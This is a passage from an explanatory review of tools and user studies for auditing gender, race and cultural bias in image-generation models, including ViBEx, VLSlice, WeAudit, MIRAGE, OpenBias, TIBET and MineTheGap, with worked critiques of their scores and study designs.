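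Both displays came from the same results, but only the table let participants work out the error rates, so a stronger reaction to the portraits isn't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers asked the Black participants directly which program was more biased, 30% chose the one shown with portraits, 18% the one shown with counts, and 51% said the two were similarly biased.

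## Plots for testing a suspected association

Image grids and averaged portraits show what a prompt produces, but users have to notice any patterns themselves. Some users already suspect a pattern, for example that a model gives grey hair to men but rarely to women. ViBEx, a tool by Eschner and colleagues, lets them type in their suspicion and plots how well the model's pictures fit it. WordBias does something similar for words.

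### Anchor concepts and test concepts

The user first chooses two anchor concepts to compare, such as "woman" and "man" or "Germany" and "Nigeria". ViBEx generates 50 pictures of each and shows them in a scrollable grid. The user then adds test concepts that may fit one anchor better than the other, such as "gray hair" or "smiling".

Users enter the concepts in a diagram called the prompting tree. Its root is the word "picture", and the lines between concepts are labeled with linking words such as "that shows a", "wearing a" or "has property". The program follows a branch to build a description, such as "picture that shows a female person". If a concept has several properties, the program lists them as adjectives, as in "young male person". A user can add the property "no" to "hair" to test for baldness, but CLIP and image models often handle negation badly, so the results need checking.

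The tree saves users from retyping the same words and records what they have tried. Users pick a colour for each anchor, and ViBEx then gives a first result by colouring each test concept in the tree to match the anchor it fits better, or grey if there is no difference.

ViBEx can test a concept in two directions. A forward query takes the existing pictures of women and men and measures how well each one matches "gray hair". An inverse query generates new pictures of a person with grey hair and measures whether they look more like "a woman" or "a man". The colours in the tree come from forward queries.

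### What the colour score measures

For a forward query, CLIP turns the picture I and the description T into vectors, e_I and e_T. ViBEx then computes their similarity:

s(I, T) = (e_I · e_T + 1) / 2

For vectors of length 1, the dot product e_I · e_T equals the cosine similarity, so the formula rescales the similarity from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. Vectors at right angles, which are unrelated, score 0.5, although Eschner and colleagues describe 0 as no correlation.

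ViBEx then puts these similarities into Bayes' theorem. Normally, the theorem can turn the share of men who have grey hair into the share of grey-haired people who are men. For an anchor concept c and a test concept t, it is

P(c | t) = P(t | c) × P(c) / P(t)

ViBEx sets P(c) to 0.5 because it generates equally many pictures for each anchor. For P(t | c), which should be the probability of grey hair in a picture of a man, it uses the average similarity between "gray hair" and the 50 pictures of men. For P(t) it uses the average over all 100 pictures. If m_man and m_woman are the averages for the two anchors, the formula simplifies to

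score for "man" = m_man / (m_man + m_woman)

The score is calculated from average similarities, which aren't probabilities, so it isn't a probability either. If the averages are 0.62 for men and 0.60 for women, the score is 0.62/1.22, or 0.508, but this doesn't mean that 50.8% of the grey-haired people are men.

The table shows how far the score can be from the real share. For simplicity, it assumes that every picture with grey hair has a similarity of 0.64 and every other picture has 0.60.

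| Men with grey hair | Women with grey hair | Men's share of grey-haired people | Score for "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 0.507 |
| 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67% | 0.508 |
| 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 100% | 0.516 |

The score stays close to 0.5 even in the most extreme case, because CLIP's similarities usually fall within a narrow range. If the cosine similarities ran from 0.10 to 0.40, the rescaled values would run from 0.55 to 0.70, and no score could exceed 0.56. In practice the score follows the difference between the two averages. It can indicate which anchor a test concept is closer to and roughly rank the test concepts, but it can't show how many pictures show grey hair.

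This makes the colours hard to interpret. Eschner and colleagues describe a scale that runs from grey at 0.5 to the anchor's full colour near 1, so a score of 0.508 would be less than 2% of the way to full colour, too little to see. Yet they point to visible differences in their example trees, where "serious" leans towards "caucasian" and "smiling" towards "latino". The software therefore probably stretches a much narrower range of scores across the colours, but the paper doesn't give that range, so a user can't tell whether a strong colour stands for a large difference or a tiny one. A legend with the actual scores would help, and a count of matching pictures would help non-experts more.

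### Following "gray hair" through the plots

To check a colour against the individual pictures, the user can open a strip plot. It has one row for each anchor and places each picture along the row by its similarity to the test concept, with the best matches on the right. The strip plot for "gray hair" confirmed that only the pictures of men included people with grey hair. The one for "painted picture" showed that most of the pictures that looked like paintings were of women, a difference in style that a chart of gender or age would not show.

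Strip plots also show differences that an average doesn't. A few pictures of grey-haired men far to the right could produce the same score as a slight shift in all the men's pictures. The plot would show a separate group of pictures in the first case and two largely overlapping rows in the second.

For the inverse query, ViBEx generated five pictures from "picture that shows a person with gray hair". It drew them in a scatterplot together with the 100 anchor pictures. The horizontal position of a picture I is

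x(I) = s(I, "man") − s(I, "woman")

so pictures that CLIP matches better with "man" lie to the right of a line at zero, and those it matches better with "woman" lie to the left. The vertical position is the picture's similarity to "gray hair". All five new pictures were near the top and on the "man" side, which agrees with the forward query.

Five out of five is suggestive, but a model that drew women in up to 45% of its grey-haired pictures could plausibly produce that result. The anchor pictures make the plot more trustworthy because they show whether CLIP can tell the two groups apart. Here all the anchor pictures of women fell on the left and all those of men on the right. If some of the women had fallen on the right, the user would have known not to rely on the line.

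ViBEx also has an intersectional scatterplot, which tests two concepts at once. The horizontal axis shows how similar each anchor picture is to one concept, the vertical axis shows how similar it is to the other, and a coloured outline identifies its anchor. One expert compared "Germany" and "Nigeria" using "woman" and "traditional clothing". The top right corner, where pictures match both concepts, contained Nigerian women in traditional clothing, while no German picture showed traditional clothing. The other corners help show whether the association is specific to women. If Nigerian men wore traditional clothing just as often, their pictures would match "traditional clothing" well but "woman" poorly, and the association would be with Nigeria in general.

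### When CLIP misreads the pictures

All these plots depend on CLIP, which can match a description with the wrong picture. For example, it matched "black person" with a dark silhouette. The colour in the tree would not have revealed this error, but the strip plot did, because it displays the pictures themselves and the silhouette was at the far right of its row.

Image models can take a word in the wrong sense as well. Eschner and colleagues wanted to use "white" as an anchor, but Stable Diffusion 3 generated people with their faces painted white, so they switched to "caucasian". Anyone looking at the grid would notice this mistake, but computing only the scores might not reveal it.

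A score can also suggest a real association for the wrong reason. One expert tested "doctor" and "nurse" on the pictures of men and women, and the scores linked doctors with men and nurses with women, although the pictures showed neither doctors nor nurses. CLIP may have responded to clothes or other details, or to its own association between gender and occupation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* cites earlier work in which CLIP matched pictures of men and women very differently with occupations such as "telemarketer" and "chemist". An inverse query later confirmed the association in Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of doctors and nurses, but the original scores were poor evidence for it.

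Some errors can be found only by comparison with a balanced set of pictures, because no single picture looks wrong. In the tree, "male" was more strongly associated with "caucasian" than with "latino". To check whether this came from the image model, Eschner and colleagues replaced the generated pictures with real photographs from the FairFace dataset, picked by hand so that men were equally common in both groups. A small skew towards "white" remained. They suggest that CLIP may treat white men as "more male" than Hispanic men, although chance differences between the photographs could also contribute.

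The team also ran two Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on FairFace photographs, with 50 for each anchor. The test measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of pictures below the same similarity value. For "beard", the gap between women and men was 65 percentage points, which is highly significant and unsurprising. For "person", the gap between Latino and white people was 16 points, which isn't significant. But with 50 photographs per group, only gaps of about 27 points or more count as significant, so the test can't rule out a moderate bias in CLIP, including one like the skew for "male".

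Eschner and colleagues suggest two ways to develop the displays. One is to highlight the parts of a picture that led to a high similarity, which would help users understand cases like the silhouette. The other is to replace the pictures in crowded plots with smooth curves. This would make larger samples easier to read but hide the individual pictures, which exposed the silhouette, unless users could still open them from the curve.

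### How people used the tool

A pilot study tested an early version of the prompting tree, which did not yet have colours. The nine participants were university students and employees with a background in computer science. They looked at a grid of pictures and added every bias they saw or suspected to the tree. Three participants compared women with men, three compared Latino with Caucasian people, and three compared Germany with Nigeria.

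The nine participants created 121 concepts, and two coders found 44 problems in the resulting descriptions. Two participants caused most of these problems. One built a hierarchy that produced phrases such as "picture with classic architecture focus content", and the other left every link as "has property", which produced "picture of a formal wear person". Among the other seven participants, 78.7% of the descriptions were correct. Many of the remaining errors came from linking words that participants had forgotten to change.

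In a few informal comparisons, Stable Diffusion 3 drew much the same content from garbled descriptions as from corrected ones, though sometimes at lower quality. CLIP's similarities also followed much the same pattern for both, but the garbled descriptions separated the two anchors less clearly, so a badly phrased concept could make a real association look weaker. Participants found it tiring to work out how the program would read their trees, so the team made it show the full description when the user points at a concept. Since these participants were computer scientists and still needed this help, non-experts would probably do better with an ordinary text box.

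Most of the biases participants listed were fairly obvious, such as beards on men and long hair on women. But all three who compared Latino with Caucasian people also noticed a gender skew. They had seen only the grid, so some associations are easy to find without scores or plots.

In the finished system, a forward query took 1.47 seconds on average. This is well above the 0.1 seconds that usually feels instant, but the user can keep working while the colour updates.

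In the main study, four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism used ViBEx in individual sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They thought aloud as they worked, then listed the concepts they considered biased. Two explored women and men, one explored Germany and Nigeria, and one explored both pairs. All four used the plots to look more closely at what they had found. They called the tool engaging and felt more aware of bias in image models afterwards. However, some had noticed that certain tendencies were visible without any testing, and it was the quick feedback that kept them engaged.

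The experts thought ViBEx would suit journalists and decision-makers, but neither group took part in either study. There was also no comparison interface. The same experts might have reached many of the same findings with a plain grid, so the study can't show how much the scores and plots contributed.

### Which discoveries held up

The experts listed 24 concepts, 20 of them about women and men. Eschner and colleagues checked those 20 by generating new pictures from the test concepts and using the FairFace classifier to count the women and men with visible faces. The table gives the results they discuss individually.

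| Test concept | Query used by the experts | Leaned towards | Confirmed with new pictures? | Presented as new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Inverse | Men | Yes | No |
| Happy | Inverse | Men | Yes | No |
| Beautiful | Inverse | Women | Yes | Yes |
| Dark skin | Inverse | Women | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Forward | Men | Yes | No |
| Nurse | Forward | Women | Yes | No |
| Long hair | Forward | Women | Yes | No |
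| Bright colours | Forward | Women | Yes | Yes |
| Naked shoulders | Forward | Women | No | No |
| Young | Forward | Women | No | No |

"Dark skin" and "bright colours" are the most likely to be new. The paper's conclusion also includes "beautiful", but its discussion of the new pictures does not include it. TIBET, an automatic tool that suggests biases to test, covered only half of the experts' 24 concepts.

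Some of these confirmations are less informative because Stable Diffusion 3 drew mostly men even for "person". A majority of men for "happy" may therefore have nothing to do with happiness. If 90% of the pictures of "a person" and 80% of the pictures of "a happy person" showed men, adding "happy" would have shifted the model towards women. The results for "beautiful", "dark skin" and "bright colours" are more convincing because they go against the model's general tendency to draw men.

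The failures are also ambiguous, because the check did not measure the same thing as the forward queries. Most of the forward queries that suggested an association with women failed the check because the new pictures showed mainly men. But the forward query about bare shoulders compared how often women and men have them, while the check measured whether most people with bare shoulders are women.

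Both answers can be right. Suppose a model shows bare shoulders in 20% of its pictures of women and 5% of its pictures of men, and draws men 90% of the time when the prompt leaves gender open. Out of 1,000 pictures of "a person", 100 would show women, 20 of them with bare shoulders, and 900 would show men, 45 of them with bare shoulders. Men would then make up 69% of the people with bare shoulders, even though bare shoulders are four times as common among women. ViBEx's score doesn't account for how often the model draws each gender, because it gives the two anchors equal weight.

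Adding "with naked shoulders" to an image model's prompt can itself change the proportion of women, so users can't predict the result of an inverse query from that of a forward query, even with perfect labels. To check a forward finding properly, the team would have needed to generate new pictures of women and men and count the bare shoulders in each group. Prompt wording also matters. For example, the experts used "young" to mean young adults, but Stable Diffusion 3 drew children.

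Non-experts need a different caption for each direction. A forward result could be captioned "This model gives women bare shoulders more often than men", and an inverse result "When you ask for a person with bare shoulders, this model usually draws a man". Someone choosing a prompt for a leaflet will usually need the inverse result, because it describes what that prompt will produce.

### Testing CLIP itself with VLSlice

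Researchers have built related tools for other tasks. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) presents an interactive display of the concepts that an image model associates with each other. In *VLSlice*, Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023) applied the method to CLIP, using existing photographs instead of generated ones.

The VLSlice user writes a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific one, such as "a photo of a CEO". From a large collection, the program selects the photographs that best match the plain caption. It then ranks them by how well they match each caption and subtracts one rank from the other:

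ΔC = percentile for "CEO" − percentile for "person"

A photograph at the 60th percentile for "person" and the 85th for "CEO" scores +0.25. Subtracting the "person" percentile helps because a clear portrait tends to match any caption about a person. ViBEx doesn't correct for this, so if one anchor produced more clear portraits than the other, many unrelated test concepts could appear to be associated with it. Using ranks also prevents scores from crowding around 0.5, as they do in ViBEx. But ranks spread out even when the underlying similarities are nearly identical, so they can make trivial differences look important.

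VLSlice groups photographs that look alike and have similar scores. The user collects groups that share a feature, such as glasses, and can ask for similar-looking groups with scores in the opposite direction. In one example, a user's collection of people with glasses scored as more CEO-like, but most of them looked masculine. The opposing group showed feminine-looking people with glasses, who scored as less CEO-like. The apparent effect of glasses was therefore partly an effect of gender. ViBEx users can look for such combinations in the intersectional scatterplot, but they have to think of both concepts themselves. However, Eschner and colleagues criticise VLSlice for giving users little control over what they test and no direct way to check whether CLIP's scores are reliable.

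Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned 22 people with training or experience in machine learning to use either VLSlice or a simpler interface, a plain list of photographs sorted by ΔC. Participants looked for features linked to "CEO" in photographs of people and to "nice" in photographs of houses. VLSlice users collected about 85 more photographs per task. Their collections were also more consistent, in that other people were better at picking out unrelated photographs that the researchers had added. VLSlice users didn't find significantly more features, but the features they found were more socially relevant. In the CEO task, 62% of what they found concerned gendered features, skin tone or age, compared with 34% for list users, although nobody had told the participants to look for social biases.

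Users of the plain list were still fairly confident, rating the consistency of their collections 5.09 out of 7, compared with 5.64 for VLSlice users. Many plain-list users had labelled a collection "formal wear" when it contained only masculine-looking people in suits. One VLSlice user made a similar collection, but after looking at the opposing groups he realised he had found "men in suits" and began a separate search for women's formal clothes.

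## Comparing prompts and models side by side

The VLSlice user who had collected "men in suits" only realised he had left out women when he looked at a different group of photographs. Similarly, if a model produces eight pictures of male engineers in an office for "an engineer", the absence of women is much easier to notice next to eight pictures of teachers, half of them women. On their own, the engineers may look like a sensible response. The second set shows that the model can draw something else, so features that seemed to come with the subject start to look avoidable.

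One explanation comes from variation theory, an idea in education research. *On Some Necessary Conditions of Learning* (Marton and Pang) argues that people can pick out a feature only if they experience it varying while other features stay the same. If everything were the same colour, for instance, nobody could notice colour. This claim is probably too strong for generated pictures, because users can compare pictures of engineers with real engineers they remember. But memory is a vague standard for judging something like the quality of a picture or the shape of a table.

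The two sets should also be similar. Gentner and Markman, in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, argue that people compare things by lining up their parts, so differences should be easier to find between similar things than between dissimilar ones. This is a good reason to change only one word of a prompt. Layout may also matter. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), people labelled texts with the help of contrasting examples. The examples alone didn't make people significantly faster, but people worked more efficiently when the display also lined up the matching parts. They may need this kind of help even more with long texts. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) found that highlighting and similar features helped people spot more differences between models when reading 50 responses.

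### Changing the prompt, the model or the date

A user can compare two prompts on one model, one prompt on several models, or one prompt on successive versions of a model. Comparing prompts shows how a change in wording affects the outputs, but only for that model. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, wording meant to make pictures of occupations more diverse had a strong effect on Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and little effect on DALL-E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, producing pictures that were uniform in a different way.

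Comparing models can show that a feature doesn't follow from the prompt. In Balestri's audit, the people GPT Image 1.5 drew for "a human being" looked 34 years old on average, while those Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew looked 24. Someone who saw only one set might not think about age.

Comparing successive versions of a model shows whether a bias is shrinking. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on the same 20 occupations, using 100 pictures per occupation from each generation. The table gives the share of pictures that a face classifier labelled as showing men.

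| Occupation | Versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL | Version 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 76–83% | 45% |
| Social worker | 71–80% | 45% |
| Pilot | 80–88% | 98% |
| Programmer | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| All 20 occupations | 77–81% | 70% |

A user who compared only pictures of teachers would conclude that the newest of these models was much fairer, and one who compared only pilots would conclude the opposite. Settings can also affect the result. The study generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, which suits version 1.5, but the two newest models work best at 1,024 by 1,024. Comparing commercial products over time is also difficult because a company can withdraw the old version, so users need to have saved its pictures with the date and exact prompt.

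### How WeAudit works

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a website where people without auditing experience can compare prompts and report what they find. Before building it, they asked 11 people aged 18 to 80 to look for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion. Ten had never used an image generator. All 11 found it helpful to see the results of two prompts side by side. One participant began with "An African man and his car" and then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to test a suspicion about how the model pairs people with objects. Another compared "Rich People" with "Poor People" and saw that the poor people all dressed alike, but she couldn't explain why this bothered her.

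The team also interviewed seven people who develop or evaluate generative AI in industry. The interviewees wanted reports to state what the user had seen, why it was harmful and whom it harmed.

The finished WeAudit website starts with a single prompt box for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users can click a button to add a second prompt and see its pictures beside the first set. A sidebar keeps all their earlier prompts and lets them bring the pictures back to the main screen. Huang and colleagues' tool, Vipera, also lets users compare prompts, but it adds charts of what the pictures contain, whereas WeAudit users have to do the counting themselves.

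Users who run out of ideas can open examples from a collection of 50, most based on expert audits. One example pairs "A politician giving a speech" with "A politician's secretary giving a speech". Each example comes with an explanation of the possible harm and a suggestion to try something similar from the user's own life. Another display shows which groups and types of harm other users have reported most and least.

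On the report form, users describe what they observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like without the problem. The last answer often makes clear what the user objected to, even if companies don't adopt it as a fix. Users can also add tags, highlight the most relevant pictures, and tick a box if the report concerns their own identity or people they know. Each report then goes to a forum, where other users can comment on it.

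### What WeAudit's users found

The main study had 45 students at a US university. After a ten-minute introduction, they used the website for 40 minutes, and for the next three weeks they could keep discussing the reports on the forum. They submitted 164 reports and tried about five sets of prompts per report.

A student from Pakistan gave the clearest example of a harm revealed only by comparison. The pictures for "Pakistani people" seemed fine until the student saw that those for "Indian people" were of much higher quality. Another report compared a "white american house" with an "african american house", and a commenter pointed out that the model generated huge houses for white people and small, dark ones for Black people. Six students found the sidebar useful for reviewing their work, and some of them recognised a harm only when they returned to earlier pictures after trying other prompts.

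About 74% of the reports compared prompts, which is weak evidence for Deng and colleagues' suggestion that the paired display may have helped users detect harm. Students spent 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page, so most reports would probably have involved comparisons even if pairs were no better than single prompts for detecting harm. The study had no group without the paired display, so it can't show how many of the reported harms students would have found anyway.

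The examples had mixed effects. Students who opened more of them submitted more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), although more motivated students may have done more of both. Many reports closely copied the examples. One student viewed "professional hairstyles vs. unprofessional hairstyles" and immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Race and gender made up 69% of the 205 tags for affected groups, even though the website highlighted neglected topics.

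Four months later, 17 students answered a follow-up survey, and 15 of them said the session had changed their awareness of how generative AI can cause harm. About half said they had since looked for bias in AI systems in daily life. The students who replied may have been the most interested, and nobody tested whether they had become better at finding bias.

### What practitioners could use

Deng and colleagues showed the reports to ten industry practitioners, most of them at large US technology companies. All ten found the reports informative and could imagine using side-by-side comparison when they ask users to test their products. Four would consider adding it to their internal tools.

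Several practitioners particularly valued the answers about why something was harmful and to whom. One liked the identity tick box because it would let a team give more weight to a report without collecting detailed personal data. The forum was useful partly because people disagreed there. For example, when one student reported on "angry person vs. angry women", another replied that the men and women had very similar expressions. Practitioners said that such exchanges explained why people disagreed, which a vote count would not.

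Some practitioners would first fix the problems that surprised forum users, and one compared this surprise to an early warning of a reaction on Twitter. Deng and colleagues object that these priorities may put the company's reputation ahead of the people the pictures harm. Practitioners also found dozens of reports hard to interpret, and wanted a severity rating and better ways to summarise large numbers of reports. The format appealed to the practitioners interviewed, but none of them used a report to change a model.

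### MIRAGE and the Pittsburgh interns

Many of the same researchers worked on a website that compares models instead of prompts. *MIRAGE* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the website with five people, who each used the prompt "a fancy dinner party" and two prompts they chose themselves. While the pictures were loading, participants explained why they had chosen the prompt and what they expected to see. They first saw only the pictures from SDXL-Lightning and answered questions about them. The website then added pictures from Kandinsky 2.2, Stable Diffusion and a latent consistency model, which is designed to produce pictures quickly.

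One participant entered "An intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and noticed only that all the workers in the first model's pictures were outdoors. With pictures from all four models on the screen, the participant saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes, while lighter-skinned workers wore office clothes and carried keyboards and notebooks. Participants had expected to see white men in the dinner party pictures. They also noticed that all the tables were long and rectangular, which they considered a Western style, unlike the round tables common in Asian cultures.

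The comparison between models may not have caused the discovery in the intern example. Each model produced eight pictures, so adding the other models increased the number participants saw from eight to 32. Participants also had more time, and had already answered questions about the first set. The researchers then asked them whether the extra models had helped them see harmful details they had missed, a question that could lead people to look for some. Another 24 pictures from SDXL-Lightning might have revealed the same link between skin tone and work.

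Combining several models' pictures can create a correlation that doesn't appear in any one model's pictures. Suppose one model draws eight dark-skinned interns in construction clothes and another draws eight light-skinned interns in offices. Skin tone is correlated with type of work across the 16 pictures, although each model's pictures all show the same skin tone and type of work. To find out whether a particular model links the two, the user has to check that model's pictures separately.

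*Seeing Twice* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports on 15 participants aged 18 to 76 and repeats the intern example. Its summary states that most participants moved from studying single pictures to looking for general patterns, but the detailed results name only four who did. Participants also began to describe each model's typical style, such as "cartoonish" or "colorful". Attention to style could help them choose a model but could also distract them from who appears in the pictures. Six sessions were in Portuguese or Chinese, and bilingual participants found that English prompts gave more accurate pictures.

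Maldaner and colleagues call for larger controlled experiments. A useful one would show every participant 32 pictures for the same length of time, either all from one model or eight from each of four. If the participants who saw four models found more of the biases the researchers already knew about, the contrast between models would be the likely reason.

### When every model has the same bias

Comparing models can't reveal a bias that they all share. The gender balance differed greatly between Balestri's two models, so a user who saw both would notice the difference at once. But about 96% of the people in both models' pictures looked white, and a side-by-side display would make this seem normal. Similarly, in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, all four model generations showed almost no women as programmers.

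Such agreement is common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) describes separately trained models, including text and image generators, that often give strikingly similar outputs. It also argues that whether models are *too* similar depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that even language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Three of MIRAGE's four models derive from versions of Stable Diffusion, so they were likely to share some biases.

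In these cases, a reference distribution is a better contrast. A tool could place the model's eight images of programmers next to a set of photographs in which the proportion of women matches the actual workforce. It could also show the results of a different prompt, although this comparison won't reveal the bias if the model draws mostly white people for both prompts.

### When the difference is due to chance

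With small sets, users can also infer a difference that doesn't exist. If two models each have a 50% chance of drawing a woman in any picture, and a user sees eight pictures from each, the number of women in the two sets will differ by at least three about 21% of the time. With four such models, the highest and lowest counts will differ by at least three about 59% of the time. A MIRAGE user could therefore easily conclude that one model is fairer than another when all four are the same. With 50 pictures from each of two models, a difference at least as large in percentage points would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

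Users also compare many features at once, such as clothes, tables and picture quality, which makes false alarms more likely. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave people charts of artificial data whose real patterns the researchers knew. More than 60% of the insights people reported were false.

Showing uncertainty helps people judge samples more accurately. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) showed people 12, 16 or 20 sales regions at a time and asked them to judge, from a sample of 20 shops per region, whether each region's shops were profitable on average. People who saw only the individual shops, as dots, did worse than a standard statistical test that didn't correct for the number of regions. People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better than that test, but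 worse than a method that did correct for it. The picture grids in WeAudit and MIRAGE are more like the dots, so their users probably need to be shown uncertainty too.

The simplest safeguard, as with ViBEx, is to generate new pictures before submitting a report. Deng and colleagues had 84 online workers judge whether each of the students' reports was clear and its reasoning understandable. The workers didn't generate new pictures, so their approval doesn't show that a pattern would appear again.

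### What users' own experience adds

Users comparing two sets of pictures still have to recognise which differences matter. In the early WeAudit sessions, one person had more to say about places where she had lived, and another found biases easier to spot in pictures of familiar jobs and activities. But most participants didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. WeAudit's examples encourage users to do so, which seems to have helped. One student marked six of their nine reports as relevant to their own identity.

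People from an affected group can also recognise stereotypes that outsiders miss. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Mack and colleagues in which people with disabilities reviewed generated pictures. The reviewers found that the pictures mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs and portrayed them as sad, lonely and incapable. Someone without a disability could see the wheelchairs and think the model had followed the prompt.

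Groups may also differ in what they count as discrimination. An article in In-Mind, a psychology magazine, describes three studies in which people from high-status groups focused more on whether someone intended to discriminate. People from low-status groups also considered the harm to the victim, and they perceived more discrimination overall. An image model has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so people who look for intent may dismiss a pattern in its outputs that others take seriously because of the harm.

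Language models may give different users different answers to the same question. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) tested this in a case study in Chile, using matched requests with different signs of the user's social and economic background. These signs changed the content and tone of the answers, most consistently on employment, and the direction of the change depended on the model. No user could discover this alone, but users could find such differences by comparing their results in a forum.

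Still, a few volunteers can't speak for everyone affected. Of WeAudit's 45 students, 31 were Asian, nine were white and three were African American. Deng and colleagues chose students because they didn't want to burden marginalised communities with an early version of the tool. That was reasonable, but it remains unclear how well the tool works for those communities. One Pakistani student's report can alert a developer to a possible problem, but finding out how many Pakistani people would consider the pictures unfair would require a survey.

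Asking more people to vote doesn't always help. On average, the online workers understood the reported harm about 80% of the time, but most of them didn't understand a few reports that everyone on the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that those reports came from members of groups that few of the workers belonged to. If a group makes up 5% of the available workers and five random workers check each report, no member of the group will see 77% of the reports about it. A tool could reduce this problem by sending such reports to members of the group first, and by still showing developers the reports that only a minority supports.

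## Tools that suggest which biases to look for

People with disabilities spotted the stereotypes in pictures of disabled people because they knew the subject. Most users don't have that knowledge for most prompts, and a chart shows only the attributes someone chose to count. A user who charts apparent gender for "a doctor" won't find out that every doctor is slim or that every hospital looks expensive. Researchers have therefore built tools that suggest attributes, and sometimes prompts, to check.

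### Asking a language model what could be skewed

Two early tools, *OpenBias* and TIBET, get their proposals from a language model. OpenBias starts with a collection of captions. For each caption, the language model names possible biases, lists the categories for each one, and writes a question that would sort pictures into those categories. An image model draws ten pictures per caption, and a question-answering model chooses a category for each picture. The severity score is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread:

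severity = 1 + (Σ p_k log p_k) / log K

Here p_k is the share of pictures in category k, and K is the number of categories. An even spread scores 0, and a set with every picture in one category scores 1. Nine men and one woman score 0.53, as do nine women and one man, while seven men and three women score only 0.12. When there are many categories, chance alone can push the score of a ten-picture set above 0.12. For example, ten pictures from a model that drew nine age groups equally often would score about 0.22 on average. When people judged the pictures, they agreed with OpenBias about the dominant category 67% of the time.

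TIBET analyses a single prompt that the user supplies. GPT-3 lists the attributes that could be skewed, then writes counterfactual prompts, which are versions of the prompt that fix one attribute, such as "a Native American philosopher". The image model draws 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual, so five attributes with three counterfactuals each would take 768 pictures. A question-answering model describes the pictures, and the program counts the words in its answers. Chinchure and colleagues measure the similarity between two sets with a concept association score:

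CAS = Σ min(w_i, w′_i) / Σ max(w_i, w′_i)

where w_i and w′_i are the counts of word i in the two sets. Suppose the original set has "man" 40 times and "beard" 20 times, and the counterfactual set has "man" 10 times and "beard" 20 times. The smaller counts add up to 30 and the larger ones to 60, so the score is 0.5.

If a prompt has no skew along an attribute, its pictures should be equally similar to all the counterfactuals for that attribute. TIBET therefore measures bias as the average distance of the similarity scores from their mean, divided by the largest value possible. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.2 for two counterfactuals are each 0.2 from their mean, and the largest possible distance for two scores is 0.5, so the bias is 0.4. For "a philosopher" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, culture, gender and facial expression had the highest bias values. Most of the philosophers were Greek, and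 "man" and "serious" were among the most common words.

Chinchure and colleagues estimated that 18% of the question-answering model's answers were wrong. In a simulation, random errors at that rate changed the similarity scores by about 5% and the bias values by about 13%. But a model that keeps making the same mistake about the same group could distort the results much more.

### What the proposals miss

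To test GPT-3's proposals, Chinchure and colleagues showed online workers ten attributes for each of 100 prompts, some proposed by GPT-3 and the rest chosen at random. The workers agreed with 90% of GPT-3's proposals, but GPT-3 had proposed only 54% of the attributes they considered relevant. For common societal biases, it had proposed 87% of the relevant attributes. A language model is thus useful for suggesting common biases such as gender or age, but less useful for others. The true share of relevant biases it proposes is probably lower than 54%, because the test could not count biases missing from the list shown to workers. TIBET also missed many of the biases that ViBEx's experts listed.

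Both tools generate their questions from the text alone. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail with the caption "The person is holding a hot dog with onions on it". OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the pictures showed no person, so the questions could not be answered. Cohen and colleagues' method instead identified the narrow range of locations and the absence of children.

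*AutoDebias* (2025) presents a method that examines the generated pictures before naming a bias. The method correctly detected 91.6% of the biases in the paper's own benchmark, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. Much of that gap may come from the benchmark, which includes details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos that OpenBias wasn't designed to find. Still, nobody would guess a sleeve tattoo from a prompt that doesn't mention one, so a tool can find such a bias only by examining the pictures.

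### Searching for revealing prompts

Someone also has to think of prompts that expose bias. MineTheGap searches for them with a genetic algorithm. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the program scores each one. It keeps the five that look most biased, has the language model write two variations of each, adds five new random prompts, and repeats.

To score a prompt, the program generates 15 pictures and has the language model write 15 more specific versions of the prompt, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". CLIP then measures the similarity S_ij between each version i and each picture j:

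score = ½ (Q[max_j S_ij] + Q[max_i S_ij]) / mean(S)

The first term finds the best picture for each written version, and the second finds the best version for each picture. Q takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, so a few poor matches don't matter. A low score means the pictures leave out some plausible readings of the prompt or show things that no version describes. The program can also list the versions that no picture matched. A non-expert would understand "none of these pictures shows a male nurse" much more easily than the score.

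The formula uses only the best match, so its result depends on whether something appears at all and is little affected by how often. A set of 15 pictures of scientists that includes one woman could match "a female scientist" as well as a set that includes seven. The method is therefore better at finding complete omissions than a nine-to-one skew.

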